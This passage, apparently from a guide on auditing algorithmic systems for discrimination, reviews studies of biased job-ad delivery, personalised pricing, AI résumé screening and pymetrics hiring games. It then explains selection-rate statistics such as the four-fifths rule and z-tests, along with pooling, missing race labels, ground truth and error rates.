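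BusinessLIVE's *Facebook targets ads along gender lines, Global Witness asserts* (2021) gives the results of the first test, in Britain. Ekklesia reports Dutch figures and combined figures for six countries from the later round, and Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026) gives the French figures.

| Where | Job advertised | Who saw the advertisement |
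|---|---|---|
| Britain, first test | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Britain, first test | Childcare | 95% women |
| Britain, first test | Pilot | 75% men |
| Britain, first test | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| France | Preschool teacher | 93% women |
| France | Mechanic | 6% women |
| Six countries combined | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
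| Six countries combined | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

Most of these gaps are far too large to be due to chance if each advertisement reached even a few hundred people. The pattern varied between countries. In India, women made up only 39% of those who saw the psychologist advertisement, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. That would fit a system that learns from local users' past behaviour. Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on a similar US study, told AlgorithmWatch that Facebook was certainly learning from past data. He had noticed that the split between men and women barely changed while an advertisement ran, which suggests that Facebook predicted the audience from the start.

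The results apply to advertisements aimed at people likely to click. An advertiser that chose a different objective might get a more even audience. Bannor, the lawyer interviewed by Anadolu Ajansı, also notes that the testers could see only the effects of sex and age. She suspects that ethnicity matters too, but the test cannot confirm it.

### The Dutch and French rulings

Global Witness and its partners complained to equality bodies and data protection authorities in both countries. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated against Dutch users on grounds of sex.

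The Dutch case is useful to other testers because the complainants did not need to explain how Meta's algorithm worked, which only Meta could have done. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute held that the test created a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to rebut that presumption and failed.

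MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta acknowledged that data on sex can feed into the algorithm and did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes. The institute held that the company had a duty to monitor its system for stereotyping and correct it. According to Anadolu Ajansı, Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

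The complainants had also found that the advertisements went to some age groups more than others, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion about sex on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. Neither ruling had the force of a court order.

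Meta's better-known reply, that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender, does not answer the test's findings, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender. Meta made a stronger argument to the French body. According to Napolitano, it said that its system tries to reach the people most interested, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

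The comparison with a sports magazine would work better for products than for jobs, where seeing the vacancy is part of having a fair chance. Anyone can buy the magazine, but a woman who wants to be a mechanic cannot choose to see a job advertisement that Facebook sends almost entirely to men, and she won't know that she missed it. If men do click on mechanic jobs more often, the predictions may still be accurate, and advertisers get more clicks for their money.

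### Instacart's grocery prices

Volunteers can test whether a system shows people different prices, as long as they all check at the same time. In December 2025, Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, and Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, published a test of the grocery delivery service Instacart. They had 437 volunteers in four cities look up the same goods from the same stores simultaneously. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, DC, volunteers saw five prices for a carton of eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79.

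The total for the same basket varied by about 7% on average. The organisers calculated that such differences could add up to $1,200 a year for a family of four. That figure is better read as the gap between always paying the high prices and always paying the low ones. If Instacart assigned prices at random, a family would probably pay a mix of both.

Because the volunteers searched the same store at the same time, ordinary price changes during the day and differences between branches could not explain the results. The test showed that people were offered different prices for the same product, but not why. Instacart said that retailers were running short, randomised price experiments that did not use personal data. The volunteers' prices could not confirm or disprove this, because random assignment and personal pricing both produce a spread of prices.

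To tell the two apart, the organisers would have to record a trait such as income and check whether one group got the high price more often. If they split 437 volunteers into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more. They would also need to repeat the test on other days, because a person who happens to land in an expensive group once may not do so again.

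Instacart defended the experiments at first, then ended all item price tests on its platform on 22 December, about two weeks after the report appeared. Retailers could still charge different prices at different stores. Before Instacart ended the tests, the press had covered the findings widely and Reuters had reported that the FTC was investigating the company's pricing tool, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The volunteers helped end the practice without proving that it discriminated against anyone.

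### Changing the name on a résumé

Testers can run far more paired résumés through a language model than they could send to employers. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) used 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and 80 first names associated with Black or white men or women. They gave every applicant the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.

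The researchers tested three open models that turn a text into a list of numbers. The closer a résumé's numbers were to those of a job description, the better the match, and the top 10% of résumés for each job counted as selected. They then ran 27 tests, one for each model in each occupation, to see whether the selection favoured one group.

Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% of the tests and women's in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the other 37%. White-associated names had an advantage in 85.1% and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Black men's names did worst, and never had an advantage or tied in comparisons with white men's names.

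These percentages show how often a gap in selection rates was statistically significant. They do not mean that the models selected 85.1% of white applicants or never selected a Black man. With this many résumés, even a small gap can be statistically significant, so an employer would also need to know the size of the gap.

To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white-associated names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the names associated with Black men. A model that scored familiar names higher would therefore produce some of the same gap. An applicant with an unfamiliar name would be at a disadvantage either way, but the developer would need to know the cause to fix it.

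Other 2025 tests found bias in the opposite direction. David Rozado gave 22 language models pairs of CVs with a man's name on one and a woman's on the other, and overall they chose the woman about 57% of the time. They also tended to choose whichever candidate came first, so a tester who always put the woman first would have mistaken an order effect for a preference for women. No single test is enough to conclude that language models favour men, because these studies used different models, and comparing texts by similarity is a different task from choosing between two people.

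### Whether a bare model can stand in for a hiring product

All of these tests used bare models, but employers rarely use a model by itself. A hiring product may remove names, add instructions, combine several scores and pass its recommendation to a recruiter.

Wilson and Caliskan argue that outsiders, who cannot access vendors' proprietary products, can use open models to approximate them because vendors also build on language models. If a vendor uses the tested model to score whole CVs, a gap between groups in the bare model is a good reason to suspect one in the product. Removing names may not remove the gap, since other details in a CV can also reveal sex or race. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, for example, marked down graduates of all-women's colleges.

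However, the rest of the product can change the result completely. In a 2025 study, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that instructions to avoid bias largely removed the gaps between groups in simple hiring tests. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be selective, gaps of up to 12% appeared in interview rates. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. A simple test can therefore miss a bias that appears in use, as well as find one that the product removes.

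Some products, such as pymetrics' games, do not read CVs. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each client's job, using at least 50 of that employer's current staff as examples of success. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of the positions they could assess showed adverse impact against Black applicants under the US standard. A name-swapping test on a language model would not have found this, because the games did not use names.

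A bare-model test is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but it is poor evidence against a named product. The evidence would be much stronger if the body could run the same paired CVs through the finished product, perhaps with the help of an employer that uses it. If both tests show a similar gap, the model is a likely source. If only the bare model shows one, the vendor may have fixed the problem, or a recruiter may be masking it. Without access to the product, the body can ask the vendor which model the product uses and whether that model receives applicants' names. The body should also date its findings, because the 2025 results concern models that vendors may have since replaced.

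### The 2026 crowd audit of AI agents

Deciding what to test is harder with AI agents, which can make many small choices while booking, buying and writing for someone. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues searched for bias in everyday decisions and asked members of the public which findings deserved attention.

One study used a US government survey of how people spend their time to generate everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. GPT-5.4 then played 20 invented people from each group, defined by race, gender or political views, and chose between two options as each person. With so few people per group, the test could reliably detect only very large gaps between two groups, of roughly 40 percentage points or more.

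The search covered 804 combinations of activity and trait and found 506 cases with a significant gap. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the others did. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

The researchers could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no gap, and they did not adjust their significance tests for the extra attempts. Four attempts at the 5% level would give a false result about 19% of the time, or in about 150 of the 804 combinations. Luck may therefore explain some of the 506 cases, but it cannot explain most of them. When the researchers repeated 306 cases on two other models, the groups came out in the same order more than 90% of the time. Because the researchers searched for gaps, the total does not show how common bias is.

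The bigger question is whether role-play results apply to real agents. A model pretending to be a Native American man is guessing what he would do, while an agent would be acting for him. If an agent made the same guess about its user, it might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, leaving him without a record in a dispute. Alexander and colleagues did not test any agents in actual use, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

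Next, 500 US adults compared the cases two at a time and chose which one needed review more, making 8,010 choices. When two people judged the same pair, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Their combined choices still ranked 70 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 expected by chance. They gave priority to cases with higher stakes and to those where every member of a group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political views.

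The comments show why such rankings need care. In one case, female characters were more likely to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". People sometimes passed over a stereotype because they believed it. The name-tag case ranked 276th out of 306, even though the split was extremely clear. Organisers should therefore include people from the groups concerned and report their objections alongside the overall ranking, since a majority could outweigh them in the ranking itself.

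Crowds can also trust a system too much. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in which 21 people examined search results, including a ranking the researchers had manipulated. Participants became less critical of the more convincing search system and did not notice the manipulation. Organisers of other crowd audits can check for this by planting a few known faults and counting how many people report them.

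## Measuring unequal outcomes in decision records

An outside body needs outcome records to measure how many real people lost out, which a paired test can't show. It has to choose which decision and which applicants to count, and find out which group each applicant belongs to. It then compares the groups' selection rates, checks whether chance could explain the gap, and looks for legitimate reasons for it. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from choosing the wrong cases to count or explaining the gap away too readily.

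### Which decision and which applicants

Suppose a retail chain's screening software passes 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, and managers then hire 15 of each. The hiring figures are equal, but the software turned away 70 women and only 40 men. Someone who looked only at the hires would miss this difference.

US agencies have traditionally started with the final result. Under the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, first issued in 1979, an employer examines the whole selection process for each job, and usually needs to examine the separate stages only if the whole process shows a gap between groups. This is reasonable for choosing which employers to pursue, but an oversight body that suspects bias in the software needs records of the software's own decisions.

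The measured gap also depends on which applicants are counted. Suppose 100 men and 100 women start an online application, and 10 men and 40 women give up during a long assessment. The software passes 45 of the remaining 90 men and 30 of the remaining 60 women. The pass rate is 50% for both men and women among those who finished, but 45% for men and 30% for women among everyone who started. The EEOC's method leaves out anyone who withdraws, although an employer may have to justify requirements that discourage one group more than another. An outside body can report both sets of rates.

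### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants for Job A. The rates are 30% and 50%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 usually indicates adverse impact, the agencies' term for a difference large enough that the employer should have to justify it.

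With more than two groups, the test divides each group's hiring rate by the highest group's rate. In an example from the EEOC, an employer hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The Hispanic ratio is exactly 0.8, so only the American Indian ratio, 0.75, is below the 0.8 threshold.

The ratio of selection rates can make a gap look small when nearly everyone passes. In a hypothetical example from the EEOC, a rule against hiring people with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of White applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact if the numbers were large enough to be reliable. When a system passes most people, an outside body should compare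 the rejection rates as well.

When the numbers are small, a single hire can reverse a gap in hiring rates. If an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the hiring rate for Black applicants is 0.75 times the rate for White applicants. But if one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a White one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The EEOC advises against acting on such a gap unless it persists over time.

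The rule also allows an exception when the pool of applicants is unusual (EEOC, 2024). For example, a recruitment campaign aimed at women may attract many who are new to the field, and women's selection rate may fall even though the employer treats them fairly.

The EEOC has moved to withdraw these guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but anyone can still use the calculation. National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected withdrawal date.

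### Checking whether luck could explain the gap

The usual check is a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap with the amount of variation that luck would normally produce. For two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and n₁ and n₂ applicants, the formula is:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together. At Job A it is 80 out of 200, or 0.4, so z = 0.20 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.02), which is about 2.9. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as Job A's, in either direction, about 0.4% of the time.

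The ratio measures the size of the gap between groups, while the test measures how unlikely a gap that large would be by chance. If Job A had only ten applicants from each group and selected three from one and five from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would be only 0.9. With 10,000 applicants from each group and selection rates of 48% and 50%, z would be 2.8, but the ratio would be 0.96.

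US agencies have disagreed about whether a gap needs to meet both standards. The EEOC's answers rely mainly on the ratio, because a significance test often misses a large real difference when an employer selects few people. In 2019 OFCCP, the Labor Department office responsible for federal contractors, said it generally didn't pursue a case unless the gap was also statistically significant, which it defined as a z of 2 or more. For fewer than 30 people it used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the exact probability of such an uneven split instead of approximating it.

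Requiring both reduces false accusations but misses more real gaps. If Job A had 100 White applicants and only 30 Black applicants, a real difference between selection rates of 50% and 30% would be statistically significant only about half the time.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose the same software also screens for Job B, where it selects 70 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants.

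| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| Job B | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both jobs have a significant gap between Black and White applicants and fail the four-fifths rule, with Black applicants disadvantaged at Job A and White applicants at Job B. The pooled figures show no gap. A Black applicant who wanted Job A is not helped by the software selecting Black applicants at a higher rate for Job B, particularly if Job B is at another company or pays much less.

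Pooling data across jobs reduces noise because the numbers are larger, and pooled figures can fairly show whether a vendor's software as a whole recommends one group less often. But people apply for particular jobs, and US guidelines call for measuring adverse impact for each job.

### Testing many jobs at once

Analyzing each job separately means running many tests, and at the 5% significance level about five in every 100 will falsely indicate a difference between the groups even if the software treats both identically.

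A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the tests from lowest to highest p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the lowest p-value, 0.001 for the second, 0.0015 for the third, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The tester finds the highest p-value that is at or below its limit, and counts that test and every test ranked before it as findings. On average, at most about 5% of the findings will be false.

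Job A's p-value of 0.0039 would not remain significant after the correction if it were the only low value among 100 jobs. It would remain significant if seven other jobs had values at least as low, because the limit for the eighth-lowest value is 0.004.

Whether a tester needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how they came to look at a job. They need the correction if they scanned a vendor's whole database for gaps, but not if they tested only that job because its applicants had complained before anyone had seen the data.

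### What the pymetrics records showed

The largest study of this kind used records from pymetrics, the vendor whose games replace CVs. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games, and a model for the position scored their play from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend". The researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection, because the average position received 2,404 applications and managers were unlikely to read them all.

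Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The rates for Asian and Hispanic applicants were 53.3% and 56.8%. All of these rates pass the four-fifths rule, as they did in the company's earlier analysis.

The researchers then tested each position separately, including only those where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. This left 772 positions for the Black comparison. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant. Of the 772, 136 showed adverse impact against Black applicants before correcting for the number of tests, and 82 (10.6%) did after. The rate might be higher or lower among the other 974 positions, which had too little data.

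| Type of job | Positions tested | Average impact ratio for Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 16 |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 8 |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Legal | 11 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 2 |
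| Other occupations | 26 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Occupation not recorded | 425 | 0.84 | 44 |
| All | 772 | 0.84 | 82 |

Even grouping positions by occupation would have hidden most of the problem, since only architecture and engineering has an average below 0.8.

The overall average of 0.84 is lower than the pooled ratio of 0.90 partly because it compares Black applicants with whichever group did best at each position. With several groups, which one comes top depends partly on luck, so this method makes every group look slightly worse, including White applicants, whose average was 0.96. But luck can't explain why the gaps were so much more common for some groups than others. After the correction, 47 of 883 positions showed adverse impact against Asian applicants, six of 748 against Hispanic applicants, and four of 877 against White applicants.

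The affected positions made up 10.6% of positions but received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, or about 40,000, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Part of the difference between the first two percentages arises because the test detects gaps more easily where there are more applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent number for Asian applicants, at the positions that disadvantaged them, was 29,320.

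Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of applications. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, makes a similar error. The Stanford HAI summary also states that the tools "increase racial bias". The study could not test this because it had no record of how the same employers chose people without the software.

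Lichtenberg notes that the researchers dispute only pymetrics' decision to pool, not its arithmetic. The company's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model during training, and an audit it paid for confirmed this in seven cases. Later applicants may have differed from the people whose data the company used for this adjustment.

The pooled figures passed the four-fifths rule but were more worrying than that suggests. The study's percentages imply about 155,000 Black applications and 640,000 White ones. With numbers that large, a gap of 5.8 percentage points gives a z of around 40, far too large to be due to chance. The gap means Black applicants received about 9,000 fewer recommendations than they would have at the White rate. The EEOC's own answers call for a significance test when the numbers are large, even if the ratio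 is above 0.8. Pooling hid how severe the problem was at particular jobs, but a significance test on the pooled data would still have found a gap.

Combining race and sex gave a less clear result. By sex alone, only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, while the figure for Black men was 35.4%. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Black women fared much worse than Black men. The study compared each of the smaller race-and-sex groups with the best-performing one, and the best rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

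### The same people turned down everywhere

Because pymetrics gave each applicant one identity number across all employers, the researchers could also count how many people it recommended for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to exactly ten. The first figure is much more reliable because it covers nearly 36,000 people, while the second covers only 522, of whom about 21 received no recommendation.

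To judge whether 10% is high, the researchers calculated how often people would be rejected everywhere they applied if decisions for different positions were unrelated. If four positions have rejection rates q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄, the chance of four rejections is q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄. The average rejection rate across positions was 41.8%, which gives roughly 0.418⁴, or 3%. The researchers used the actual rates for the positions each person chose, and still found more people rejected everywhere than unrelated decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications.

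Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious job applications to large employers. Rejection by every employer an applicant tried was about as common as it would be if the employers' decisions were independent. For applicants who tried four employers, the predicted rate was 33.3% and the actual rate was 28.9%. For those who tried ten, the predicted rate was 6.4% and the actual rate was 3.2%. Both differences could be due to chance.

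The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a vendor, because real applicants differ in ability. Suppose half of them have an 80% chance of passing at any employer, the other half have a 20% chance, and four employers decide separately. About 21% of applicants would fail at all four, compared with 6% if everyone had a 50% chance. Kline and his colleagues removed most of this effect by designing their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Bommasani and colleagues accept that, without a measure of applicants' quality, they can't tell whether the people pymetrics repeatedly rejected would have done the jobs well.

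Direct evidence also links employers' decisions. Pymetrics stored a person's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several companies. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two positions with the same model received the same score for both. Few applicants did so, and shared models therefore explain little of the 10%.

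Someone whom pymetrics rejected several times could still have succeeded with another of its models. The researchers asked the company to score 1,000 random applicants with hundreds of its models and got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models. Because people don't apply for 495 jobs, the researchers also limited each person to models linked to the ones they had faced. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

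An outside body can study repeated rejection only if it can follow one person across employers. The workforce statistics that large US employers send to the EEOC contain totals that don't identify individuals, so a regulator would probably have to get individual records from the vendor, as the researchers did.

### How far the pymetrics results reach

The records end in 2022 and cover one vendor's games, so they can't show how software that reads CVs with a language model behaves in 2026. Employers also used the recommendations in different ways, and some divided "recommend" into finer grades. The researchers don't know whom any of the employers hired.

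The US legal standard may not apply to all the positions. Only 16% of the applicants reported living in the United States, and more than half gave no country.

The study also did not test whether the games predict job performance, which affects how to interpret a gap at a given position. Under the US guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact must produce evidence that the test works. OFCCP did not accept a seller's claim that its test was "validated", and it applied the same requirements to AI-scored games as to written exams.

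Finally, about 60% of the applicants had no recorded race. Some had declined to give it, and some employers had not allowed pymetrics to ask. Employers that allowed the question may have been more confident that the data would show little adverse impact, in which case the study could have missed some of the worst positions. The researchers expect they undercounted adverse impact because they had to leave out many positions and applicants. Their totals are probably too low, but the ratio at any one position could be too high or too low.

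### When group labels are missing

Suppose a company's records cover 800 applicants. The software selected 100 of the 200 applicants known to be Black and 110 of the 200 known to be White. The ratio of Black to White selection rates is 0.91, and z is only 1.0. The software also selected 200 of the other 400 applicants, whose race is unknown. The table shows how much the result depends on how many of those 200 are Black and how many are White, assuming the 400 are half Black and half White.

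| Assumption about the 400 unknown applicants | Black selection rate | White selection rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50% | 55% | 0.91 |
| The software selected 80 of the Black and 120 of the White applicants | 45% | 57.5% | 0.78 |
| It selected no Black and all White applicants | 25% | 77.5% | 0.32 |
| It selected all Black and no White applicants | 75% | 27.5% | 0.37 |

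The last two rows are extreme cases and very unlikely. The second row is the main concern because a moderate difference among the unknown applicants is enough to bring the ratio below 0.8. With 400 people in each group, z would be 3.5, so a gap that had seemed negligible would become large and statistically significant.

An outside body can narrow the range by comparing applicants with and without labels. If the two groups have similar selection rates, jobs and application dates, the labelled applicants are more likely to be typical, though this is not proof. A follow-up survey of even 100 unlabelled applicants would help more, if most of them reply.

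Using personnel files to fill in missing race or sex labels can make measured selection rates less accurate. An employer usually knows the race or sex of everyone it hired, but not of everyone it rejected, so the files add labels mostly for successful applicants. This raises the measured selection rate of every group, by an amount that depends on how many of the group's rejected applicants had already given their details.

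The EEOC's guidelines give US employers a reason to keep these records. If an employer has no data on adverse impact, and a group makes up a noticeably smaller share of its workforce than of the local labour market, agencies can infer adverse impact from the missing data.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

Where nobody has recorded race, as with most US car loans, an outside body can estimate it. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname, taken from the census, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

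P(race given surname and place) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(place given race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all races have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose half the people named Williams are Black and half are White. If a neighbourhood's share of the country's Black population is four times its share of the White population, the probability that a Williams who lives there is Black is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%.

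The method works better for groups than for individuals. Many Black and White Americans have the same surnames, so the method relies heavily on addresses to distinguish them, and it will tend to classify a Black family in a mostly White suburb as White. Marriage, adoption and mixed ancestry cause further errors. Surnames don't indicate sex, so an outside body would have to guess it from first names.

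Random errors in race labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 38% of Black and 50% of White applicants, a true ratio of 0.76, and the two groups are the same size. If the method labels 80% of each group correctly, 20% of the people in each labeled group will belong to the other group. The measured rates become 40.4% and 47.6%, and the ratio rises to 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule.

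Errors in labeling applicants' race can instead exaggerate the gap when they are linked to the decision. In a hypothetical city with two districts, a lender considers only where applicants live, approving 60% of those from North and 40% of those from South. Of Black applicants, 70% live in South, while 70% of White applicants live in North. The true approval rates are therefore 46% for Black applicants and 54% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.85. A method that labels everyone in South as Black and everyone in North as White would produce rates of 40% and 60%, a ratio of 0.67.

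An outside body should therefore test the method on applicants whose race it knows, ideally from the same records, and check whether the estimated gap matches the real one. Bommasani and colleagues had no names and used only the race applicants reported.

### What can explain a gap, and what can hide it

A gap too large to be explained by chance may still have a cause other than bias. Pooling records can create such a gap, and it can also hide a real one. Suppose the retail chain's head office accepts 20% of applicants and its shops accept 60%, with no difference between men and women at either. If 80 women and 20 men apply to head office, and 20 women and 80 men apply to the shops, the chain accepts 28 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men. The women's acceptance rate is 0.54 times the men's, but only because most of the women applied to head office, where jobs were harder to get.

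This kind of comparison is called controlling for a factor, in this case the job. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that simple measures don't separate bias from differences that such factors explain, such as a gap between men and women that reflects their education. His thesis includes a test for rankings whose internal workings the auditor can't see. The test removes the part of both the ranking and the applicants' group that the chosen factors can predict, then checks whether the remaining parts are still related.

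Choosing which factors to control for is difficult. Suppose software picks staff for promotion using their managers' ratings, and men and women work equally well, but managers give a high rating to 60% of the men and 30% of the women. The software promotes 80% of people with high ratings and 20% of the rest, so it promotes 56% of the men and 38% of the women, a ratio of 0.68. But men and women with the same rating are promoted at the same rate. An analyst who controlled for ratings would therefore report no bias, even though the ratings introduced it.

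An analyst could make the same mistake with the pymetrics data. Each model's recommendation depends only on how a person played the games, so two people who play identically get the same result whatever their race. Controlling for play would therefore make the gap disappear at every position, including the 82 with adverse impact. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that she suspects the games measure behaviour that acts as a proxy for race, though the study has no causal evidence for this. One game has people inflate balloons to test their willingness to take risks, and someone who has been poor may well play it more cautiously.

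Before an outside body controls for a factor, it should ask whether the job requires that factor and whether earlier bias could have shaped it. A driving licence is a fair control for a driver's job. The body should control for a manager's rating only if there is evidence that it tracks the quality of the work, and for unbroken employment only if there is evidence that people with a gap in their CV do the job worse. If the evidence is uncertain, the body can publish the difference in outcomes both with and without the control, so that the employer has to defend the factor publicly.

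## Measuring how often a system is wrong, and for whom

Selection rates show whom a system selected, but not whether its decisions were correct. To count mistakes, an outside body needs the ground truth for each case. For software that a benefits office uses to flag fraud, the false positive rate is the share of honest claimants it flags, the false negative rate is the share of fraudsters it misses, and precision is the share of flagged people who are fraudsters. These three figures can differ widely for the same system, so it matters which one a vendor quotes.

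### Where the correct answers come from

| Source of ground truth | Example | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later events | Whether a borrower repaid | Nobody recorded the event, or the decision itself changed it |
| Expert review | Doctors rereading patients' files | Experts disagree, or follow the system's answer |
| Reference test set | Photographs of people whose identity the tester knows | Some labels are wrong, or the cases are easier than real ones |

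The recorded event is often only a stand-in for the one that matters, even though later events seem the most objective evidence of whether a prediction was right. Studies of software that predicts reoffending can count only the offences that come to light. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people with no recorded reoffence had therefore probably reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, comparing the groups' error rates can mislead.

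A decision can also change the outcome. If a doctor treats a patient because of a warning and the patient stays well, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Experts should judge cases without seeing the system's answer, and two of them should independently grade at least a sample. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who each approve 90% of answers will agree on 82% of them even if they grade at random. If they actually agree on 90%, they exceed chance by 8 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement.

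Reference test sets contain mistakes too. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used sets. Such mistakes distort the measured error rate most when the system is rarely wrong. If a system gets 2% of yes-or-no questions wrong and the answer key is independently wrong on 5%, the measured error rate is 6.8%. The tester should recheck the cases where the system and the key disagree, along with a sample where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would miss cases where both are wrong, making the system look more accurate than it is.

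### Outcomes known only for approved cases

A lender's records don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans, just as an employer's records don't show how rejected applicants would have performed. An outside body usually can't make the lender approve a random sample of the people it would refuse to find out.

It can sometimes use differences between decision-makers instead. Suppose a lender assigns applications to two loan officers at random. For every 1,000 applications, the strict officer approves 600, and 30 of those borrowers default. The lenient officer approves 800, and 64 default. The extra 200 loans therefore produced about 34 defaults, which means that roughly 83% of these borrowers, whom only the strict officer would have refused, repaid their loans. This estimate assumes that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, and it doesn't cover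 the 200 applicants whom both officers refuse.

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between New York City judges in a similar way to study pretrial release decisions. Without such a comparison, an outside body can report the error rate among approved cases but should leave the rate among rejected cases blank.

Fraud records have the same gap, because an office finds fraud only in the claims it investigates. Investigating a random sample of unflagged claims would show how much fraud the software misses.

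### A fraud flag that is usually wrong

Suppose the benefits office's software has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of fraudulent claims, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of honest ones. If 1% of claimants commit fraud, 10,000 claims divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
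| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

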